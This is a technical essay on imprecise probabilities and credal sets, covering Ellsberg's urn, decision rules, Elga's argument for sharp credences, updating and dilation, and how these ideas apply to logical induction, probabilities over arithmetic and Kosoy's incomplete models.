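Under the worst-case rule, red is better than black, and black-or-yellow is better than red-or-yellow. Many people choose this way in experiments, but no single distribution produces both preferences. Preferring red to black requires Pr(red) > Pr(black), while the other preference requires Pr(black) + Pr(yellow) > Pr(red) + Pr(yellow), and therefore Pr(black) > Pr(red).

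Rules other than the worst-case rule also produce this pattern. In Ellsberg's own proposal, which Mahtani describes, the agent picks a best estimate from the set and values each bet at a weighted average of its expected value under that estimate and its lower expectation. If the estimate is 1/3 for each colour and the weights are equal, black is worth 1/6 and red-or-yellow is worth 1/2. Both are still worth less than the bets they are compared with, but by a smaller margin than under the worst-case rule. Some explanations do not involve credal sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage. It also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than economists usually assume.

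### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which preferences the worst-case rule describes. The person in their theory chooses between acts, and an act gives a lottery over outcomes for each state of the world. They use six axioms:

- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
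- Certainty-independence: a preference for f over g stays the same when we mix both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the person is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.
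- Non-degeneracy: the person strictly prefers some act to some other act.

The theorem is that the first five axioms hold if and only if the person ranks acts by the lower expectation of some utility function u over some nonempty closed convex set C of distributions. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If the sixth axiom also holds, C is unique.

Standard expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which requires preferences to survive mixing with any act. The agent in the urn example violates it. The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but the preference reverses if a fair coin decides whether to replace the chosen bet with a bet on yellow. The mixture of red and yellow has a lower expectation of ½ × (1/3 + 0) = 1/6, while the mixture of black and yellow has ½ × 2/3 = 1/3. Mixing both bets with a fixed payment could not reverse the preference,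 because the payment adds the same amount to both. The example also shows uncertainty aversion, since black and yellow are worth 0 each but an even mixture of them is worth 1/3.

In their proof, Gilboa and Schmeidler assign each act the utility of the constant act that the person finds equally good. The axioms imply that this value is a concave function that scales with the stakes. Such a function is the minimum of a family of linear functions, each of which is an expected value under some distribution.

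The theorem assumes uncertainty aversion without showing that rationality requires it. The set C is derived from the person's preferences, so it need not match what the evidence supports. The theorem also covers only a single choice at a single time, so it does not specify how C should change when the person learns something.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Several other decision rules use credal sets. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six criteria on one numerical example, including the optimistic rule of choosing the option with the highest upper expectation. Besides the worst-case rule, philosophers mostly discuss maximality and E-admissibility. Maximality rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every member of the set. E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected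 value under at least one member.

Suppose the agent facing the urn can bet on black, bet on yellow, or take 0.30 for certain.

| Option | Expected value | Worst-case rule | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet on black | b | no | permitted | permitted |
| bet on yellow | 2/3 − b | no | permitted | permitted |
| 0.30 for certain | 0.30 | chosen | permitted | ruled out |

Whatever b is, one of the two bets is worth at least 1/3, so the sure 0.30 is never the best option and is not E-admissible. But neither bet is better than 0.30 for every b, so all three options are maximal. The worst-case rule selects the sure 0.30, the only option that is not E-admissible.

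The disagreement disappears in this case if the agent may toss a coin to choose between black and yellow, because the coin toss is worth 1/3 under every member of the credal set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compared the three rules in 2003 and showed that allowing such mixtures doesn't always help. If the credal set lacks part of its boundary, comparing options two at a time can still fail to identify the options that are best under some member.

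The worst-case rule ranks all options, whereas maximality and E-admissibility can permit several without ranking them. A full ranking is convenient for building a learning algorithm, because the algorithm then has one number to maximise. Someone who adopted credal sets to suspend judgement may prefer a rule that leaves the choice open.

### The dispute over sharp credences

A sharp credence is a degree of belief expressed as a single number. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, three of the main defenders of credal sets, all hold that sharp credences can be more precise than the evidence supports. Levi calls a precise judgement on poor evidence "unwarranted and arbitrary". Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence (how far it favours one outcome over another) from its weight (how much evidence there is). A Bayesian may give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads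 in 50 of 100 tosses and to a coin of unknown bias that has never been tossed. With credal sets, the first coin can have the single value 50% and the second every value from 0% to 100%.

Defenders of sharp credences reply that a single distribution also represents the difference between the two coins, because it responds differently to new evidence about each. Under Laplace's rule, seeing one head raises the forecast for the untested coin from 50% to 67%, but for the tested coin only to 50.5%. The same reply could be made for logical inductors, whose prices for conjunctions contain information that the price of a single sentence lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the distribution represents this difference but points out that the difference cannot justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, since both bets have an expected value of 50 cents. This objection is persuasive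 only to people who already think the preference is rational.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends indeterminate beliefs with an example. Someone wonders whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe, finds serious arguments on both sides, and cannot weigh them. An open letter for a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If the person's credence had been exactly 50%, this slight evidence should move it off 50%, but someone with no idea how to weigh the arguments could reasonably remain undecided. DiGiovanni admits that the end points of an interval are also arbitrary, but argues that an interval is still less arbitrary than a single number. DiGiovanni also answers the objection that good forecasters beat chance with precise numbers, replying that their record concerns geopolitics over a few years and does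 not show that unlimited precision helps, even there.

Precise probabilities do better than sets of probabilities in at least one kind of test. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated players who see four tosses of a coin and then bet on heads, bet on tails, or abstain, 1,000 times in a row. The coin's bias is fixed and unknown. A Bayesian player who initially treats all biases as equally likely did at least as well as every rival tested so far, and better than the players with credal sets. But this player has the true bias among its hypotheses, so realizability holds. The simulations do not cover the case where every precise hypothesis is wrong, which is the case for which Kosoy and Appel want sets of distributions.

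The best-known argument against credal sets comes from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. An agent knows it will be offered two bets in quick succession. It cares only about money and will learn nothing about H between the bets.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

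Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both is irrational. An agent with a sharp credence never refuses both, because A is unattractive only when H is at least 60% likely, and then B is attractive. Suppose instead that the agent's credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. The expected value of A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality permits the agent to refuse each bet and end up with nothing.

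Elga considers several repairs. The agent could act on the midpoint of the interval, 45%, but would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which brings back the precision that credal sets were meant to avoid. The agent could narrow the interval to 60–80% after refusing A, but refusing a bet gives no evidence about the weather. The agent could also plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga objects by imagining two situations, one in which Sally has refused A and one in which she was never offered it. B has the same consequences for her in both, so in Elga's view rationality cannot require her to accept it in only one of them.

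Elga was wrong to count the worst-case rule among the failures. Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga agreed in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that it escapes the argument. An agent who has accepted A can lock in $5 by accepting B, while refusing B leaves a worst case of −$5. An agent who has refused A will also refuse B, because B's worst case is −$7.50, and so will get nothing. An agent who foresees this accepts both bets. Sally's case is not an objection here, because holding A does change what B adds to the agent's total winnings.

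Defenders of more permissive rules question the standard. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. The argument resurfaced in a July 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter proposed choosing at the outset among four plans: A only, B only, both, or neither. "Both" beats "neither" whatever the weather, so the agent can exclude "neither" without a rule about intervals. This settles the choice of plan, but an agent with a credal set may no longer want to follow the plan when the time comes to carry it out.

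### Hearing that the ball is not yellow

An agent is dynamically consistent if the choice it makes after learning something matches the plan it chose in advance. A Bayesian who maximises expected utility is automatically consistent in this sense. An agent that follows the worst-case rule can be dynamically inconsistent if it updates its credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes's theorem to each member separately.

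Suppose the agent in the urn example receives 1 if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, the agent is told "not yellow" and bets on red or black for a prize of 1. In advance, the plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, so its lower expectation is 2/3. The plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, and its lower expectation is 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

Then the agent hears "not yellow". Under the member with parameter b, the probability of red becomes

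(1/3) / (1/3 + b),

which is 1 when b = 0 and 1/3 when b = 2/3. A bet on red now has a lower expectation of 1/3. A bet on black has a lower expectation of 0, because there may be no black balls at all. The agent switches to red.

Before the news, the prize for yellow protected the plan to bet on black, since an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. The news rules out yellow under every distribution, which removes this protection, so the agent switches to red, a switch it can foresee. Judged in advance, betting on black before the news is worth 2/3, while hearing the news and then betting on red is worth only 1/3. The agent would therefore give up any amount below 1/3 to avoid free and relevant information. Elga notes this kind of behaviour as a drawback of the worst-case rule.

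*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows that the problem is not limited to one update rule. In a version of the game where yellow pays 0, the agent plans to bet on red. After "not yellow", the two games offer identical bets on identical balls, so an agent who considers only what can still happen must choose the same colour in both and cannot carry out both plans. Elga's point about Sally does apply here, because the agent's past makes no difference to the remaining payoffs.

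Hanany and Klibanoff preserve the agent's plans by letting the update depend on the whole decision problem. Their rules apply Bayes's theorem only to some members of the set. In the game where yellow pays 1, the agent could keep the members with b at least 1/3, so that red has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2 after the news. In the worst case, a bet on black is then worth 1/2 and a bet on red 1/3, so the agent bets on black as planned. In the game where yellow pays 0, the agent would keep the members with b at most 1/3 and bet on red. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that consistent rules of this kind exist for all worst-case preferences, provided that every member gives the observed event a positive probability. However, two agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they faced different choices. Infra-Bayesianism has its own update rule that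 removes the reversal.

*A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012) found that more subjects ignored the excluded branch than kept to their original plan, and the difference was larger among subjects who disliked unknown odds. This is evidence about how people choose, and doesn't settle which requirement a designer should drop.

Updating every member separately can also make beliefs less precise, which is called dilation. Suppose you know nothing about a claim P, so your credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether P is true paints over both sides of a fair coin, writes the true one of "P" and "not P" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it. Before you see the result, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with "P" showing, so it landed heads if and only if P is true, and your credence in heads now ranges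 from 0 to 1 as well. Seeing "not P" would have had the same effect. Either way, the worst-case value of a ticket on heads drops from 1/2 to 0.

Critics find it absurd that seeing the result of the toss should give you any evidence about heads. Joyce replies, as Mahtani reports, that it does give you evidence, but you don't know whether it points towards heads or tails. For example, if P were "you have won the lottery", seeing "P" would make you nearly certain of tails. This seems to explain dilation adequately as a fact about evidence, but it doesn't help an agent who has to choose by the worst case. Such an agent still predictably loses by looking at the coin.

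### Thin evidence and unfinished reasoning

Philosophers who defend credal sets appeal to cases where evidence is sparse. Elga, who opposes the view, illustrates it with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Defenders say that no single number is the right probability that the next object will be toothpaste, however much computing power the person judging has. DiGiovanni likewise denies that indeterminate beliefs are estimates of a credence we would reach by thinking longer, and distinguishes this position from infra-Bayesianism, which is about environments more complex than the agent.

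Logical uncertainty is the opposite case, since a reasoner with unlimited computing power would be certain whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. The arguments of Levi, Walley and Joyce therefore don't directly support assigning this claim an interval around 10%. Miriam Schoenfield's position is the closest to what a bounded reasoner needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, evidence always supports a precise credence, but real agents needn't have one because their capacity to compute is limited. On this view, an interval for a mathematical sentence describes how far the reasoner's calculation has got, and it ought to shrink as the calculation continues.

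Updating every member separately does not guarantee this. Suppose the credence in a hypothesis ranges from 0% to 100%, and evidence arrives that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Members near 0% move up, but others even nearer to 0% take their places, so the range stays the same. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of complete initial ignorance and recommended starting with slightly less ignorance. A range of 10% to 90% becomes 50% to 98.8% after the same evidence. A reasoner who starts with a range of 0% to 100% for a mathematical sentence can therefore narrow it only with a proof, a refutation or other conclusive evidence. One who starts with 10% to 90% can learn from partial evidence, but has as little support for choosing those two numbers as a logical inductor has for its first price.

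## Sets of probabilities over mathematical sentences

The most direct way to apply credal sets to mathematics is to keep a set of probability distributions over sentences and shrink it as the reasoner proves theorems. Each sentence then has a lower and an upper probability, and the gap between them ought to close as more theorems are proved. How useful this is depends on which logical constraints each distribution must satisfy from the start.

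### Boole's problem

George Boole, better known for the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", also studied what the probabilities of some statements imply about the probability of another. *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019) reports that he considered this his most important work. The problem is one of linear programming, which means minimising or maximising a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints. Theodore Hailperin later used this method to find the best possible bounds on the other statement's probability, and Nils Nilsson brought the approach into AI research in 1986 under the name "probabilistic logic".

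Suppose φ has probability 0.7 and "φ implies ψ" has probability 0.8, where "implies" means only that φ is false or ψ is true. The sentences φ and ψ have four possible combinations of truth values.

| φ | ψ | φ implies ψ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | a |
| true | false | false | b |
| false | true | true | c |
| false | false | true | d |

The premises say that a + b = 0.7 and a + c + d = 0.8. The four probabilities add up to 1 and none is negative. It follows that b = 0.2, a = 0.5 and c + d = 0.3, but the premises leave open how the 0.3 divides between c and d. The probability of ψ is a + c, so it can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. With 0.6 in place of 0.7, an example of Nilsson's that *Lp* (2013) repeats, the range is 0.4 to 0.8. *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives the general rule:

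Pr(φ) + Pr(φ implies ψ) − 1 ≤ Pr(ψ) ≤ Pr(φ implies ψ).

The distributions that fit the premises form a credal set, and 0.5 and 0.8 are the lower and upper probabilities of ψ. Someone who wants a single number can choose the member with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the premises allow. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* notes that this member is unique. Here it has c = d = 0.15 and gives ψ probability 0.65, although 0.55 is equally consistent with the premises.

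Probability intervals widen along a chain of reasoning. Suppose a reasoner starts from a certainty and applies one implication after another, each with a probability of 95%. The lower probability of the conclusion drops by five points with each step, reaching 50% after ten steps and 0 after twenty, while the upper probability stays at 95%. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with the general result that doubts about the steps at worst add up. Mathematicians do not usually lose confidence this quickly, because they have reasons to think that the steps won't all fail separately. A set containing every distribution that fits the premises does not reflect those reasons.

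The calculation is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. With n basic statements, there are 2^n combinations of truth values. Linear programmes that consider only selected inequalities are fast, but *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018) points out that they lose most of the power of propositional reasoning. Richer logics are harder still. In *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025) study a logic that can express upper and lower probabilities, and its consequence problem is PSPACE-complete.

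Arithmetic is harder still, because its sentences contain phrases such as "for every number". No program can always tell which combinations of truth values are consistent, so Nilsson's method may never finish setting up its equations. *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) objects that the method either finds the exact interval or gives no information. This is a serious fault in a tool for unfinished reasoning, which should provide some information before the reasoning is complete.

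### Omniscience or vacuity

The probabilities 0.7 and 0.8 were inputs to the calculation. A reasoner without such inputs could start with all distributions over some collection of possible worlds, and the result would then depend on which worlds the collection contains.

If the sample space contains only worlds in which all the consequences of the axioms are true, every probability distribution in the set gives every theorem probability 1. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* makes the underlying point that when probabilities are assigned to worlds, logically equivalent sentences have the same probability. The sentence "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" therefore has a lower and an upper probability of 1 if it is true, and of 0 if it is false. The distributions can differ only on sentences that the axioms leave open, so the reasoner is as logically omniscient as any Bayesian.

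Now suppose the worlds need only be plausible in the sense used in logical induction, meaning that they obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and contain the theorems proved so far. If those theorems don't yet force φ to be true or false, φ is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. The set includes a distribution that puts all its weight on a world where φ is true and one that puts all its weight on a world where φ is false, so the interval for φ runs from 0 to 1.

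In this version, every sentence has one of three intervals: 1 if the theorems imply it, 0 if they imply its negation, and 0 to 1 otherwise. The set contains the same information as the list of theorems. It shrinks as the reasoner proves more theorems, but a reasoner who verified Goldbach's conjecture for a billion even numbers would still assign the conjecture the interval from 0 to 1.

One compromise is to require every distribution in the set to respect all theorems with proofs below a certain length. This changes which claims are certain but produces no narrow intervals, because each claim about a digit still jumps from complete ignorance to certainty once its proof is short enough. Another is to check relations among only a few sentences at a time, as fast approximations do. This lets more distributions into the set, which can widen the intervals but never narrow them.

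### Ten claims about one digit

Suppose a reasoner is given ten claims about a distant digit of π, one for each value from 0 to 9, and has proved only that exactly one of them is true. The reasoner's set of probabilities contains every distribution over the ten values, so "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is not a 7" both have probability intervals from 0 to 1.

Someone offers tickets for 80 cents each. A "not 7" ticket pays a dollar if the digit is not 7, and there is a similar ticket for every other value. An agent that follows the worst-case rule refuses a single "not 7" ticket, because the ticket's payoff has a lower expectation of 0. The agent accepts a large enough bundle of tickets for different values, because at most one of them can lose.

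| Tickets for different values | Cost | Lowest payout | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 | $0 | −$0.80 |
| 4 | $3.20 | $3 | −$0.20 |
| 5 | $4.00 | $4 | $0 |
| 6 | $4.80 | $5 | $0.20 |
| 10 | $8.00 | $9 | $1.00 |

The agent buys six or more tickets, so the set represents the logical relation between the claims, but it contains no information about how often sevens occur. If the seller offers "not 7" tickets on a thousand different far digits, the agent refuses them all, because one member of the set assigns probability 1 to all of those digits being 7. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, the agent forgoes about $100 in profit. A logical inductor's prices for such tickets converge to 90 cents if no efficient method predicts the digits, though convergence may take arbitrarily long.

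The agent could require every member to treat the ten values alike. Each value then gets exactly 10%, so the set is an ordinary precise probability, and the agent has assumed what it was supposed to learn. Alternatively, it could admit exactly the distributions that give each value between 8% and 12%. It would then pay up to 88 cents for "not 7", but no theorem about π excludes the other distributions. The evidence for excluding them is inductive and comes from the record of earlier digits, so a rule that only removes worlds contradicted by theorems cannot use it.

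### The same worst case inside logical induction

The definition of logical induction also implicitly uses the set of all distributions over plausible worlds. To decide whether a trader exploits the market, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every plausible world. The lowest of these values equals the lower expectation over all the distributions, because an average is never below the lowest value averaged. Likewise, the highest value equals the upper expectation. In terms of credal sets, a trader exploits the market if, across all days, the lower expectations of its holdings' value stay above some fixed bound while the upper expectations have no upper bound.

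A trader that buys one "not 7" ticket for 80 cents has a lowest plausible value of −80 cents. The worst-case agent refuses the ticket because of this possible loss, but the trader may buy it because the definition allows it to lose any fixed amount. If the trader keeps winning, its gains pay for further bets, and its orders influence the price of the next ticket.

An agent can therefore use the worst-case calculation and still learn from experience. The agent with the set fails to learn because it applies the calculation to each offer separately and rejects any offer that could lose, so it never takes the small risks that would be worthwhile on average.

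### Markets with two prices

The other way to bring sets into logical induction is to give every sentence two prices. *Imprecise Probability I* treats the lower probability as the price at which the reasoner buys and the upper probability as the price at which it sells. The gap protects the reasoner against better-informed customers. In the essay's example, dealers in a company's shares widen the gap before an earnings report because some traders may have private information. A reasoner who deals in mathematical sentences has the same problem when a customer has a faster computer.

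Dragonevskiy restates Peter Walley's result that such prices avoid a sure loss if and only if some coherent assignment of single probabilities lies within all the intervals. For the ten claims about a digit, buying at 5 cents and selling at 15 cents is safe, because a probability of 10% for each claim is coherent and lies within the intervals. Selling all ten at 9 cents each guarantees a loss, because the seller takes in 90 cents and pays out a dollar.

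Quoted prices can also imply tighter ones. A reasoner who offers to buy each of the ten claims at 10 cents has in effect offered to sell "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents, because buying the other nine for 90 cents is the same bet as selling that one. Quoting a selling price of 30 cents would therefore be needlessly cautious. Walley's "natural extension" calculates all such implied prices with the same kind of linear programme as Boole's problem.

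A logical inductor must set informative prices to avoid exploitation, but a market with separate buying and selling prices does not. If the market buys every sentence at $0 and sells it at $1, no trader can ever profit from it, and its prices contain no information. Widening the interval between the two prices never gives a trader a new opportunity, so a criterion that only rules out exploitation cannot favour a narrow interval over a wide one. A two-price market therefore needs a second criterion that rewards narrow intervals.

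In finance, *Dynamic α-DS mixture pricing in a market with bid-ask spreads* (Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2025) averages buying and selling prices using a weight that expresses pessimism. If the prices are 0 and $1, the average depends only on the chosen weight. *If I assign a probability p to an event and my friend*, an essay on how two people with different probabilities should bet, distinguishes between quoting a price, which expresses a belief that nobody can exploit it, and trading at someone else's price, which expresses doubt. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't determine how far apart a reasoner's own buying and selling prices should be.

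The study of random sequences offers a better candidate. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (De Cooman and De Bock, 2021) considers a forecaster who gives the same probability interval for every term in a sequence of zeros and ones. Roughly, the sequence is random for that interval if no computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount at the forecaster's prices from a finite stake without ever going into debt. Every sequence is random for the interval from 0 to 1, and a sequence that is random for one interval is random for any wider one. One could therefore ask the forecaster for the narrowest interval for which the sequence is random.

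Sometimes that interval has to be wide. If the chance of a one keeps changing between 40% and 60%, a forecaster limited to a constant forecast may need the whole range. A forecaster who knew the pattern could do better, but De Cooman and De Bock prove that some sequences are random for a constant interval but not for any more precise computable forecasts, so for those sequences the interval is not a simplification of a more precise computable theory. *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) shows that two classical definitions of randomness, one based on betting and the other on statistical tests, still agree for interval forecasts under certain conditions. It also connects each interval forecast with a set of probability measures.

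*Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017) shows that a narrowest acceptable interval may not exist, because the acceptable intervals can keep shrinking towards a limit that is itself unacceptable. *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (2021) compares six definitions of randomness and finds that a narrowest interval exists under some of them. No finite record of outcomes can identify that interval, because all six definitions concern infinite sequences.

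A larger difficulty arises when the sequence comes from mathematics. The digits of π are computable, so a computable bettor can work out each digit before betting on it. If the forecaster sells "the next digit is a 7" at 15 cents, the bettor buys only when the next digit is a 7, and multiplies its money by more than six each time. As long as sevens keep appearing, the forecaster must raise the selling price to $1 and, by the same argument, lower the buying price to $0. The narrowest acceptable interval for the digits of π is then 0 to 1. A version of this standard for mathematics would have to limit the bettors' computing time, as logical induction does.

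Dragonevskiy proposes training language models so that their stated probabilities leave no opportunity for guaranteed profit. In the version with intervals, a score for accuracy would push the interval's two prices together, and bettors who find unjustified precision would push them apart. Dragonevskiy conjectures that the interval's width settles at the uncertainty the evidence supports, but has not proved this in general or tested it.

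The experiments in the same paper use single probabilities, and they show that training against bettors alone can easily go wrong. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions while penalising it for the profit that the best simple betting strategy could make. The median inconsistency between claims and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs, accuracy on questions requiring a chain of comparisons fell to chance. The model could avoid exploitation by giving every claim a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth. When Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims with known answers, eight of ten runs passed the test for stability, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% when training without the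 bettors.

Intervals would make the uninformative solution even easier to reach, so an accuracy term would probably still be needed. In mathematics, that term could use only sentences that someone has already settled. How well a reasoner does on open sentences would depend on how closely they resemble the settled ones.

### Why no program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic

Logical omniscience is also a problem of computability. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from two requirements of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The language must be rich enough for science, so it should at least include arithmetic, and the probabilities must be accessible to someone who wants to reason with them, which ideally means computable. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir had proposed a system for rich languages in 1982. For purely arithmetical sentences,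 it has three conditions:

- Every truth of arithmetic has probability 1.
- The probabilities of incompatible sentences add up.
- The probability that some number has a given property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. This is the Gaifman condition.

No probability function that satisfies all three is arithmetically definable, meaning that no formula of arithmetic describes its values. Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability. The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. If a formula described the probability function, "φ has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth.

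Mercier and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition causes the same trouble even if the first condition, which puts truth into the system directly, is replaced by the requirement that the theorems of Peano arithmetic have probability 1. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, a finite calculation proves this, and the conjecture has probability 0. If it is true, a finite calculation proves each instance, so the first n instances together have probability 1 for every n, and the Gaifman condition gives the whole conjecture probability 1. The same reasoning works for sentences with more layers of "for every" and "there is", so every sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

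The condition is also hard to avoid, because Mercier and colleagues prove that it follows from the other two if every model contains only the named objects (here the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on), a common assumption. Gaifman and Snir knew that their functions were undefinable, and proposed requiring definability only for simple sentences about empirical matters. Mercier and colleagues reasonably reply that this gives up the arithmetic that made the language rich.

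The Gaifman condition is desirable because it lets a growing list of instances confirm a general claim. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) proves that some priors over sentences support this kind of confirmation. But Garrabrant and colleagues report a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that the resulting distribution has no computable approximation. Logical inductors do not satisfy the condition. Their limiting price is $1 for every finite version of the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but less than $1 for the claim itself.

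Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker system based on provability. Theorems have probability 1, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B if the axioms prove that A and B are incompatible. Some functions that satisfy these conditions are definable. One construction goes through a list of all sentences and adds each to the axioms, unless the axioms and earlier additions refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The function gives probability 1 to everything in the resulting theory and 0 to everything else. Averaging several such functions produces probabilities between 0 and 1.

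A program can approach these probabilities in the limit, but no one knows at any finite stage how far off the current estimate is, or in which direction. Mercier and colleagues consider such convergence useless in practice: "a miss here is as good as a mile." They point out that statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but only when they know something about the rate of convergence. The limiting prices of a logical inductor also satisfy the weaker axioms and have the same defect.

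No function that satisfies the weaker axioms is computable. If one were, a program could go through all sentences in order and choose either the sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of its choices positive. The choices would never contradict the axioms, because whatever the axioms refute has probability 0. The program would therefore produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

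One can extend Mercier and colleagues' arguments to sets of probability functions, though they don't discuss such sets. If every member has to satisfy the Gaifman condition and give theorems probability 1, the set has only one member, because the only such function on sentences of arithmetic gives truths probability 1 and falsehoods probability 0.

Under the weaker axioms, sets can have many members, but their lower probabilities still cannot all be computable. The program in the proof can use upper probabilities, which are computable whenever the lower ones are. The upper probability of A is at most the sum of the upper probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B", so if A has positive upper probability, at least one of the other two does too. The program can therefore always continue, and again produces a theory that Gödel's theorem rules out.

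Sets have one advantage here. The set of all functions that satisfy the weaker axioms has a lower probability of 1 for theorems and 0 for everything else, so a program can start every sentence at 0 and raise it to 1 when it finds a proof. Similarly, it can start the upper probability at 1 and lower it to 0 when it finds a refutation. The interval at each stage always contains the final one. Mercier and colleagues find that probabilities a program can only approach in the limit lack this kind of reliable bound. However, the bounds are reliable because they are vacuous, since every sentence not yet proved or refuted has an interval from 0 to 1.

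A computable set therefore has to include functions that give some theorems a probability below 1. Mercier and colleagues similarly suggest allowing single functions to include "impossible worlds" that contain undiscovered contradictions, and requiring only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. The plausible worlds of logical induction are of this kind, and a program can compute the intervals they give at any stage. But a set that constrains the probability of an open sentence any further must exclude some distributions that no proof has excluded, and the reasoner can choose which ones only by how well each has predicted the sentences already settled.

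## Incomplete models: betting markets that learn a set of distributions

An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. It fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. Kosoy (2017) showed in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that the betting market of logical induction can learn such models from data. Each hypothesis is a set from a list, and gamblers bet on it. The sets that survive the betting can exclude distributions that no proof excludes.

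### Every second bit copies the one before

In a sequence such as 11 00 11 11 00, every second bit copies the one before it, while the other bits need not follow any computable rule. Hutter remarked in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that any child would soon predict the copied bits, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's universal predictor would. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found that the predictor in its original form, M, fails on some of these sequences, although a normalised version learns to predict the copied bits.

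A Bayesian mixture can miss the pattern because its hypotheses gain or lose credit on every bit, including the free ones. Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses:

- Copying: each free bit is a fair coin flip, and the next bit copies it.
- Mostly ones: every bit is independently a 1 with probability 99%.

Suppose that 95 of the first 100 pairs are 11 and five are 00. The copying hypothesis gives each pair a probability of 1/2, so its total log loss is 100 bits. The "mostly ones" hypothesis loses 0.029 bits on each 11 and 13.3 bits on each 00, or about 69 bits in total. The odds in its favour are then nearly 1.9 billion to 1. The next time a free bit is 0, the learner gives a probability of about 1% that its copy is also 0, although the copying has never failed.

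The incomplete model for copying is the set of all distributions under which every second bit equals the one before it with probability 1. It makes no prediction about the free bits, so it can't lose credit on them. Kosoy gives two other examples. One predicts only that the next number in a sequence of numbers from 0 to 3 will be odd. The other describes a sensor that has three possible readings and gives a uniformly random one 30% of the time, so each reading always has a probability of at least 10%. Several incomplete models can be true of the same sequence.

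### What the theorem promises

Let F_n be the forecast after n observations, which is a probability distribution over the whole infinite sequence. Let M_n be the incomplete model M after a Bayesian update of each of its members on those observations. Kosoy's theorem is that for any countable list of incomplete models there is a forecaster such that, for every M on the list and every true distribution μ in M,

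d_n(F_n, M_n) → 0 as n → ∞

with μ-probability 1. Here d_n is a measure of distance, and the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest member. This weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. Some set on the list must contain the true distribution, but an adversary may choose which member is true, and may even choose the free bits after seeing the forecasts.

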